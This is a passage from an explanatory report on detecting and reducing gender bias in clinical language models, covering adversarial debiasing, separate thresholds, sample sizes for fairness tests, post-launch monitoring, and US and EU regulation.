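Adversarial debiasing leaves the notes as they are and trains the model to hide gender. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the patient's gender from the model's internal numbers, while the model learns to make that guess harder. Zhang and colleagues added this to further pretraining on the MIMIC-III notes. Their model read two passages at a time, with one discriminator for each, and the total penalty was

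*L* = *L*(words) + *L*(next) + *L*(gender₁) + *L*(gender₂).

The first term is the usual penalty for mispredicting hidden words. The second is for misjudging whether one passage follows the other, which is part of BERT's standard training. The last two are the discriminators' penalties for predicting the wrong gender.

Training normally lowers the penalty by following the gradient, the rate at which the penalty changes as a number in the model changes. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the gradient passing from the discriminators to the language model by −λ, with λ set to 1. The discriminators still learn to guess better, but the reversed gradient trains the language model to make their guesses worse.

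For example, raising one of the model's numbers slightly might lower the word penalty at a rate of 0.2 and the gender penalty at a rate of 0.5. Ordinary training would raise the number. With the reversed gradient, the net benefit of raising it is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training lowers it, which hides gender but makes word predictions slightly worse. A larger λ hides gender more strongly but risks more damage to the model's language ability.

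| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Significant recall gaps (57 tasks) | 13 | 9 |
| Significant specificity gaps | 20 | 20 |
| Significant parity gaps | 25 | 25 |
| AUROC for predicting gender | 0.917 | 0.867 |

The classifiers kept most of their accuracy, with AUROC for death in hospital, for example, falling from 86.7 to 86.0 percent. But a new classifier could still recover gender from the model, and Zhang and colleagues judged the drop in recall gaps insufficient for hospital use. Each version was trained only once, so the random seed could account for much of that drop. When the same method was used to hide the patient's language, the number of significant recall gaps stayed at seven before correction for multiple tests and rose from one to five after correction.

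Zhang and colleagues suspect that the discriminators were too small to compete with BERT. Gender information may also have remained in outputs that the discriminators did not receive. They received only the last layer's output for the token that summarises the passage, while the classifiers used that token's output from the last four layers. BERT predicts pronouns from its output at the blank, which the discriminators did not receive either.

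### Why hiding gender leads to equal prediction rates

If a model's internal numbers contained no information about gender, a classifier using only those numbers would flag men and women at the same rate, because a difference in rates would mean the numbers did contain such information.

Flagging men and women for a disease at equal rates is wrong when its prevalence differs between them, because some errors become unavoidable. In the billing codes, once the swapped columns are corrected, 38.0 percent of men and 25.8 percent of women had coronary atherosclerosis. If a classifier flags 33 percent of each group, it must miss at least 5 in every 100 men, or 13 percent of the men with the disease, and wrongly flag at least 7 in every 100 women.

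Agmon and colleagues also tried to remove gender by repeatedly removing the directions in the model's word representations that separated masculine from feminine names of diseases and drugs. A simple classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 0.93 to 0.37, but the model got worse at predicting readmission and length of stay. It predicted length of stay less well than a BERT model with no medical training.

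Zhang and colleagues suggest moving the adversarial step to fine-tuning, where the diagnoses are available. The discriminator could then compare only patients with the same diagnosis. This would push the classifier towards equal recall and specificity for men and women without requiring it to flag both groups equally often.

### Hiding the date instead

Agmon and colleagues proposed a different target for the discriminator in TeDi-BERT, a small BERT model trained on clinical trial abstracts. Older trials included fewer women, so the researchers trained the discriminator to predict whether an abstract was from 2010–2013 or 2016–2018. The model learned to represent older abstracts more like newer ones without having to remove information about gender. A further penalty kept the model close to a normally trained copy, because the model could otherwise keep the discriminator from telling the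 periods apart by representing every abstract identically.

For readmission, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men. The average error in predicted length of stay fell by 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half, for each gender. Predictions for women improved, but by these rounded figures the gap between the genders did not shrink in either task.

The method needs real dates, and MIMIC-III's dates are randomly shifted to protect privacy. A hospital has the real dates of its own notes, but the method makes sense only if the newer notes are less biased. It could also blur real medical changes, such as a new disease or treatment.

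### Changing pronouns late in pretraining

The *Pythia* experiment described earlier, which replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the text used near the end of pretraining, is the most direct test of whether pronouns in the training text cause bias. At every size tested, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the models became less likely to choose the stereotypical pronoun for an occupation, and their general language ability changed little.

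Further pretraining also comes late in a model's training, so this result gives some reason to expect that edited notes could shift the pronouns a model uses. But the experiment swapped pronouns in only one direction, and the largest model came to favour pronouns that contradicted the stereotype. A hospital should swap pronouns in both directions and treat such a reversal as a failure. The experiment also used general text and occupations. Repeating 7 percent of pretraining meant processing 21 billion tokens for each model.

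### Correcting the bias during fine-tuning

It may be better to reduce bias in the labelled examples for a task than in the notes used for further pretraining. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) attributes most of the variation in bias after fine-tuning to the fine-tuning data, which agrees with the results of Steed and colleagues. Augmenting the labelled examples takes few resources, and the team can check the effect on the classifier directly.

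A hospital with many classifiers may not want to correct each one separately. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* tested whether one correction could be shared among them. The researchers fine-tuned a model on one or more tasks while reducing bias, discarded its final classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a new task without further correction. Some of the reduction in bias carried over. The hospital would still have to test every new classifier, since ordinary fine-tuning could bring the bias back.

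### Separate thresholds for men and women

A threshold is the score above which a classifier flags a patient. In the earlier screening example, the classifier had a recall of 80 percent for men and 70 percent for women, and gave fewer false alarms for women. Lowering the threshold for women might raise the number of cases found from 56 to 64 among the 80 women with the condition, and the number of false alarms from 16 to 32 among the 320 women without it. Recall would then be 80 percent and specificity 90 percent for both men and women.

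Separate thresholds for each gender work when the classifier ranks patients about equally well within each gender but scores one gender too low. *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury* describes such a case, although its models did not use text. Separate thresholds cut the recall gap by 57, 44 and 13 percent in three models, without retraining. If the classifier ranks women less accurately, equal recall will produce more false alarms for women than for men, and the team needs better data or a better model.

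Separate thresholds for women and men raise a legal question. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits sex discrimination in health care, as Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. Separate thresholds explicitly treat the sexes differently, but a single threshold that misses more women than men could also disadvantage women. A hospital should get legal advice before choosing either.

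The ethical objection to separate thresholds is that a man and a woman with the same score may receive different care. Whether this is fair depends on how the score relates to true risk. If a score of 8 percent corresponds to a true risk of 8 percent in men and 12 percent in women, separate thresholds correct for an error in the score. If the true risk is 8 percent for both, the hospital needs another reason to treat them differently, such as evidence that treatment helps one sex more. *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* cites a proof that common fairness measures cannot all hold at once except in special cases, so the hospital has to decide which errors matter most. It also needs a rule for patients whose recorded sex is missing or does not fit the two categories.

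Adjusting thresholds leaves the language model unchanged, so it cannot correct the pronouns in a note the model drafts. Activation patching can change a model's choice of gender, but researchers have used it to study bias, not as a tested clinical remedy.

### How well the evidence supports these remedies

Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies, published up to November 2022, on reducing bias in healthcare algorithms. In 86 percent of them, researchers reported that their method reduced bias. The review gives several reasons to doubt that figure: the studies had no common standard for success, none tested a method in real clinical use, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

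The review is also only loosely relevant to clinical notes and gender. Gadhoumi and colleagues selected studies of racial and ethnic bias, and only eight also examined gender. In the review, all the researchers who changed the data or the training reported that their own methods succeeded. The review does not list the adversarial experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which was less successful.

A hospital should therefore treat each remedy as an experiment and repeat the tests of pronouns, classifiers and generated text after applying it. The table lists remedies worth trying for each of the four origins of an association in a language model, and for errors that arise in the classifier.

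| Origin of the bias | Remedy to try | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Real difference in prevalence | Usually none; keep sex available to the model and check outside figures | Removing gender worsened clinical predictions for Agmon and colleagues |
| More men than women in the notes | Weight or resample the notes | Mixed results in classifiers; no result from further pretraining |
| Documentation bias | Add missing facts from laboratory tests or questionnaires; filter or edit the notes | Filtering helped some age groups and harmed others for Ive and colleagues |
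| Associations created or strengthened in training | Swap pronouns in part of the text; try adversarial training | Clear effect of pronouns on occupations in *Pythia*; weak effect of adversarial training for Zhang and colleagues |
| The classifier's examples or threshold | Add gender-swapped examples; consider separate thresholds | Good results for swapping on a small test by Sogancioglu and Kaya; thresholds depend on the classifier |

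## Decide whether and how a hospital should use the model

The harm a gender association can do depends on how the hospital uses the model. A bias towards men that barely matters in billing could delay a woman's treatment if it lowers her risk score. A hospital should therefore approve each use separately and, before testing, write down which results would stop deployment.

### Risks in four uses

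In billing, the model reads a finished note and proposes codes for the diagnoses in it. If it has learned to associate heart disease with men, it may omit the code for a woman whose note mentions the disease. Her treatment that day stays the same, but the omission can affect her later, because hospitals use codes to choose patients for follow-up and to label training examples for other models. A gender-swap test suits this use well because the diagnosis is already in the note, so changing "he" to "she" should change only the codes specific to one sex. The hospital should stop deployment if the model misses documented diagnoses clearly more often in the female versions of the notes than in the male versions.

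A risk score can harm a patient more directly. If a woman with early sepsis scores too low, no alert appears and staff may start treatment hours later. The main test compares recall for men and women on the hospital's own records, preferably using outcomes that don't depend on a doctor's suspicion, such as death or a routine laboratory value. The hospital should not deploy the model if the recall gap exceeds the hospital's limit. It also should not deploy the model if recall for women is lower than staff achieve without the tool, which can happen even when overall recall improves.

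When the model drafts notes, omissions are more dangerous than wrong pronouns, which a clinician will usually notice. If the draft mentions a woman's anxiety but leaves out her chest pain, the next doctor has no reason to ask about it. The blind comparison of gender-swapped versions described for summaries can also reveal omissions in drafts. The hospital should stop using the model to draft notes if the women's drafts leave out more of the important findings than the men's.

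To measure how often the model writes the wrong gender, reviewers only need to count the errors in a sample of drafts. If they find none in 300 drafts, the true rate is very likely below 1 percent, because with no errors found, the upper 95 percent confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of drafts. A hospital that drafts 50,000 notes a year could still have up to 500 such errors annually, so it may want a larger sample.

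Search tools rank records by how well they match a question, such as which patients have symptoms of heart failure and could join a trial. Staff then read only the top of the list. If the model scores women's notes as a poorer match for "heart failure", some eligible women will never be invited, and nobody will know they were missed. To test for this, clinicians read a set of records in full and mark the eligible patients. The team then checks what share of eligible men and what share of eligible women appear in the part of the list that staff would read, and repeats the search with the gender words swapped. The hospital should not use the tool if swapping alone pushes eligible women out of that part.

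### Own notes, another hospital's notes or a general model

A model further pretrained on the hospital's own notes best fits the hospital's shorthand and patients, and auditors can count and read the training text. The model may also learn the way local staff write about women. The results of Jiang and colleagues favour this option for risk prediction with plenty of labelled outcomes.

But privacy can rule it out for generative models. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model further pretrained on 378,035 notes from 192 family practices. When they prompted it with a patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, the output repeated text from the patient's training notes word for word in 95.9 percent of cases. The output also helped identify patients who had had an abortion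 (AUROC 0.91) or had HIV (0.82). When the prompt contained only public details, such as age, gender and occupation, the output identified these patients no better than chance.

These figures are close to a worst case, because the notes still contained names and every patient in the training set had a sensitive diagnosis. Template text also accounted for 36 percent of the repeated tokens. In an earlier study, simple probes recovered little sensitive information from a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III, so a small masked model that returns only a risk score is probably safer.

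A hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's notes saves the cost of training one, but the model reflects the other hospital's patients and habits, and the buyer usually cannot read the notes. Accuracy can also drop when a model is used at a different hospital, as it did for the bias detector of Landi and colleagues. A hospital should choose such a model only if it beats a general model on local records, for both women and men.

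General models were trained on few hospital notes, but they have gender biases of their own, as the synthetic records of Huang and colleagues showed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of gender bias, 15 of which reported it. Several studies concerned recommendation letters, legal text or other subjects far from patient care, and Omar and colleagues warn that researchers publish negative results less often. The review is therefore weak evidence of how often a clinical tool would fail.

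A current general model is still the sensible starting point for drafting and searching because it needs no training on patients' notes. The supplier may replace the model at any time, so the contract should give the hospital enough notice to repeat its tests.

### An acceptance test

Suppose a hospital tests a risk classifier on 400 women and 500 men who had the condition. The classifier finds 300 of the women (75 percent) and 400 of the men (80 percent), a recall gap of 5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

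√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) = 0.028,

or 2.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.5 to 10.5 points. With the men's recall, the classifier would have found 20 more of the 400 women. At the upper end of the interval, that number would be 42.

The interval includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant. That alone is not enough to approve the classifier, because testing fewer cases widens the interval and makes a real gap less likely to reach significance. It is better for the hospital to set the largest gap it would accept, for example 5 points in either direction. The classifier passes if the whole interval lies within that limit and fails if the whole interval lies beyond it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Here the interval includes zero but extends to 10.5 points, so the result is inconclusive and the classifier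 has not passed.

The table shows what a test can detect if true recall is 75 percent for women and 80 percent for men.

| True cases in each group | Margin of error for the gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±16.3 points | 9% |
| 100 | ±11.6 points | 14% |
| 200 | ±8.2 points | 22% |
| 500 | ±5.2 points | 47% |
| 1,090 | ±3.5 points | 80% |

Researchers usually aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (80 percent power), which here takes about 1,090 true cases in each group. If 7 percent of patients have the condition, the hospital needs the records of about 15,600 women and as many men. Showing that a classifier is fair takes a similar number of cases. If true recall is 80 percent for both groups, about 1,000 cases in each give an 80 percent chance that the upper end of the interval for the gap stays below 5 points. Keeping both ends within 5 points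 of zero takes more cases.

### When there are too few cases

A hospital that sees 200 women with the condition each year would need about five and a half years of records to reach 1,090. Four hospitals of that size using the same classifier would need about 16 months. They only need to exchange the numbers of cases found and missed for each gender, so no notes leave any hospital. They should calculate the gap within each hospital and then average the gaps. If they pooled the cases instead, a hospital with many women and poor recall for everyone could create a gap that exists in none of the four.

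A gender-swap test can detect smaller effects because the patients are the same in both versions. Suppose the team rewrites the notes of the 400 women as notes about men. The classifier now flags 12 women it had missed and misses 2 it had flagged. If the gender words made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3 percent of the time. The team therefore has good evidence of an effect, although the net change is only 10 of 400 women, or 2.5 points. The swap cannot detect a gap caused by what clinicians wrote or left out, so it doesn't replace the comparison of recall.

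The hospital can also run the classifier in the background, without showing anyone the scores, until enough cases have accumulated. If the condition is too rare even for that, the hospital can let staff add a check because of a high score but not cancel one because of a low score. A woman whom the classifier misses should then get the care she would have had without it, as long as staff don't start to treat a low score as reassurance.

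### Monitoring after launch

Approval applies only to the patients and software that the hospital tested. The hospital should rerun a fixed set of test notes after every software update, and repeat the count by condition when it opens a new unit or its patient population changes. It should also test again before extending a tool from intensive care to the whole hospital, because the share of women may be higher across the hospital than in intensive care, as it is in MIMIC-IV.

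A hospital needs enough months of data to compare the model's recall for women and men reliably. With 20 true cases in women and 25 in men each month, the monthly gap in recall has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, so most of its change from month to month is noise. Over a full year, the margin falls to about 7 points.

The tool can also distort the figures used to monitor it, because doctors look harder for a disease in the patients it flags. Suppose 100 women have the disease, the tool flags 75, and doctors find only 5 of the other 25. The hospital records 80 cases, so recall appears to be 94 percent instead of 75. Suppose the tool also flags 80 of 100 affected men, and doctors find 15 of the other 20. Recall for men appears to be 84 percent. The tool seems to work better for women, even though it misses more of them. To avoid this, the hospital can test a random sample of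 unflagged men and women, or check who returns later with the disease.

Clinicians' corrections are another source of evidence, so the software should store each draft or score, what the clinician changed, and the patient's recorded gender. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a pilot in which Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses AI to screen requests for treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 percent after clinical review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. The example does not concern gender, but a hospital can calculate the same rates separately for men and women.

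Clinicians correct only the errors they notice. If they correct 4 percent of drafts about women and 2 percent of drafts about men, the model may be making more errors about women, or clinicians may be reading those drafts more carefully. A second reader can find out which by checking a random sample of signed notes from each group for missed errors.

### When drafted notes become training data

A hospital that uses a model to draft notes may later train the next model on them. Suppose clinicians writing without a model record a symptom for 80 percent of the women who report it, and each model's drafts mention it nine-tenths as often as the notes it was trained on. The first model's drafts record the symptom for 72 percent of the women. If uncorrected drafts make up half of the next training set, that set records it for 76 percent, and the second model's drafts for 68.4 percent. Later models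 level off near 65 percent, because clinicians still write half of the notes. If drafts made up the whole training set, the figure would keep falling, from 72 to 64.8 and then 58.3 percent.

The same loop can occur with billing codes. If a model omits a woman's diagnosis and nobody adds the code, her record becomes a negative example in the next classifier's training data.

The evidence for this loop is indirect. Some hospitals already draft notes with software, and Jiang and colleagues trained models on a hospital system's notes. Staff copy or import so much of the text in progress notes that one drafted sentence could spread to many later notes. The privacy experiment showed that a model can reproduce passages from its training notes. But none of these researchers followed an error from a draft into a later model, or compared the effect on men's and women's notes. The loop is still plausible,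 and a hospital can guard against it without waiting for proof.

The simplest precaution is to label software-drafted text in the record and keep the label when staff copy it. The team can then leave that text out of the next training set or give it less weight. The team should also keep notes from before the drafting software arrived and check whether symptoms appear less often in newer notes about women than in older ones. A change in patients or treatment could cause the same drop, so the team should compare software-drafted notes with notes that staff typed in the same period.

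### Who is responsible under the law

In the United States, the main duty falls on the hospital. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans sex discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". A hospital must not discriminate through its use of such tools, according to the text in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure sex. For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination, according to the copy of the regulation published by CustomsMobile (2024).

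These provisions do not require equal recall or forbid a tool from using sex as an input. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the government has not specified how often a hospital must assess a tool. The provisions cover tools that support clinical decisions, which clearly include risk scores, but not automated medical coding. The general ban on sex discrimination still applies to the hospital's health programmes.

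The wording leaves open whether a pronoun in a note counts as an input that measures sex. A hospital should assume it does, since a model can pick up the patient's gender from the notes. The ban on discriminating through a tool applies either way.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision support tools among the affected provisions, so that section's duties concerning sex remain in force. However, the government cannot use the voided provisions to protect a transgender patient whom a tool misgenders.

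Separately, since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to provide 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply, including its training data, validation and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of specific demographic data among them, so a hospital could find out whether a tool used the patient's sex. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, lets developers decide whether their own product counts as predictive, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*.

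The government is ending the requirement to supply these facts, often called a model card. The new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). It also ends federal certification checks on how developers manage risk and monitor for declining performance (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Hospitals will have to secure this information by contract. For gender bias, the contract should require the share of men and women in the training notes, the model's recall for each gender, the number of true cases behind each recall figure, and the same figures after every update.

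The EU's AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system, and some on the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that trains a model and puts it into service under its own name is both. High-risk systems include emergency triage software and most AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, including by sex. The deployer must monitor the system and assign people to oversee it.

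These duties do not apply yet because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now in force, have delayed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, including triage software, as December 2, 2027. For AI in medical devices, Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar rules for AI, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

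One amendment could make audits easier. According to Orrick, it extends the legal basis in data protection law for certain processing of personal data to detect bias. Medical device law and data protection law still apply during the delay.

### Whether audits are worth the cost

The US government's reasons for dropping model cards are also arguments against audits. According to Nonalgorithmic, officials said that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that compliance costs discouraged investment. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that when officials proposed the change, they said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. They expect the whole rule, including this change, to save $1.55 billion.

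Some research supports this view. Young and Matthews found no significant sex differences in decisions about pain, and van Aken and colleagues found that swapping the gender words barely changed the average risks their classifiers predicted. Many hospitals also have too few cases to measure a moderate gap, and no reliable way to fix one if they find it.

An audit can lead to deaths if it delays a useful tool. Suppose a classifier would raise recall for women from 60 to 75 percent, while recall for men would reach 80 percent. In a hospital with 200 affected women a year, a one-year delay would miss 30 women the classifier would have found. If the classifier had the same recall for women as for men, it would find 10 more women a year, so the delay would miss as many women as the 5-point gap would in three years.

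This is a strong argument against slow audits, but a basic audit can be quick because the hospital has to measure recall before launch anyway, and splitting the result by gender adds almost no work. In this example, the hospital could launch the classifier and work on the gap afterwards, because women would already do better with the tool than without it.

Model cards may still have been useful even though few clinicians read them. Some of the public comments described by Nonalgorithmic argued that the cards' real readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. Hospitals cannot assume that somebody else has checked a model for bias. Omar and colleagues cite a survey of AI decision support tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that none included a bias evaluation.

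How much a hospital should test and monitor a model depends on how it will use the model and who built it. A hospital that buys a risk tool needs to measure recall by gender, run a gender-swap test and keep a log of corrections. It can skip the pronoun scores and repeated training runs, which mainly help a developer find out where a bias came from. A hospital that trains its own model needs those too.
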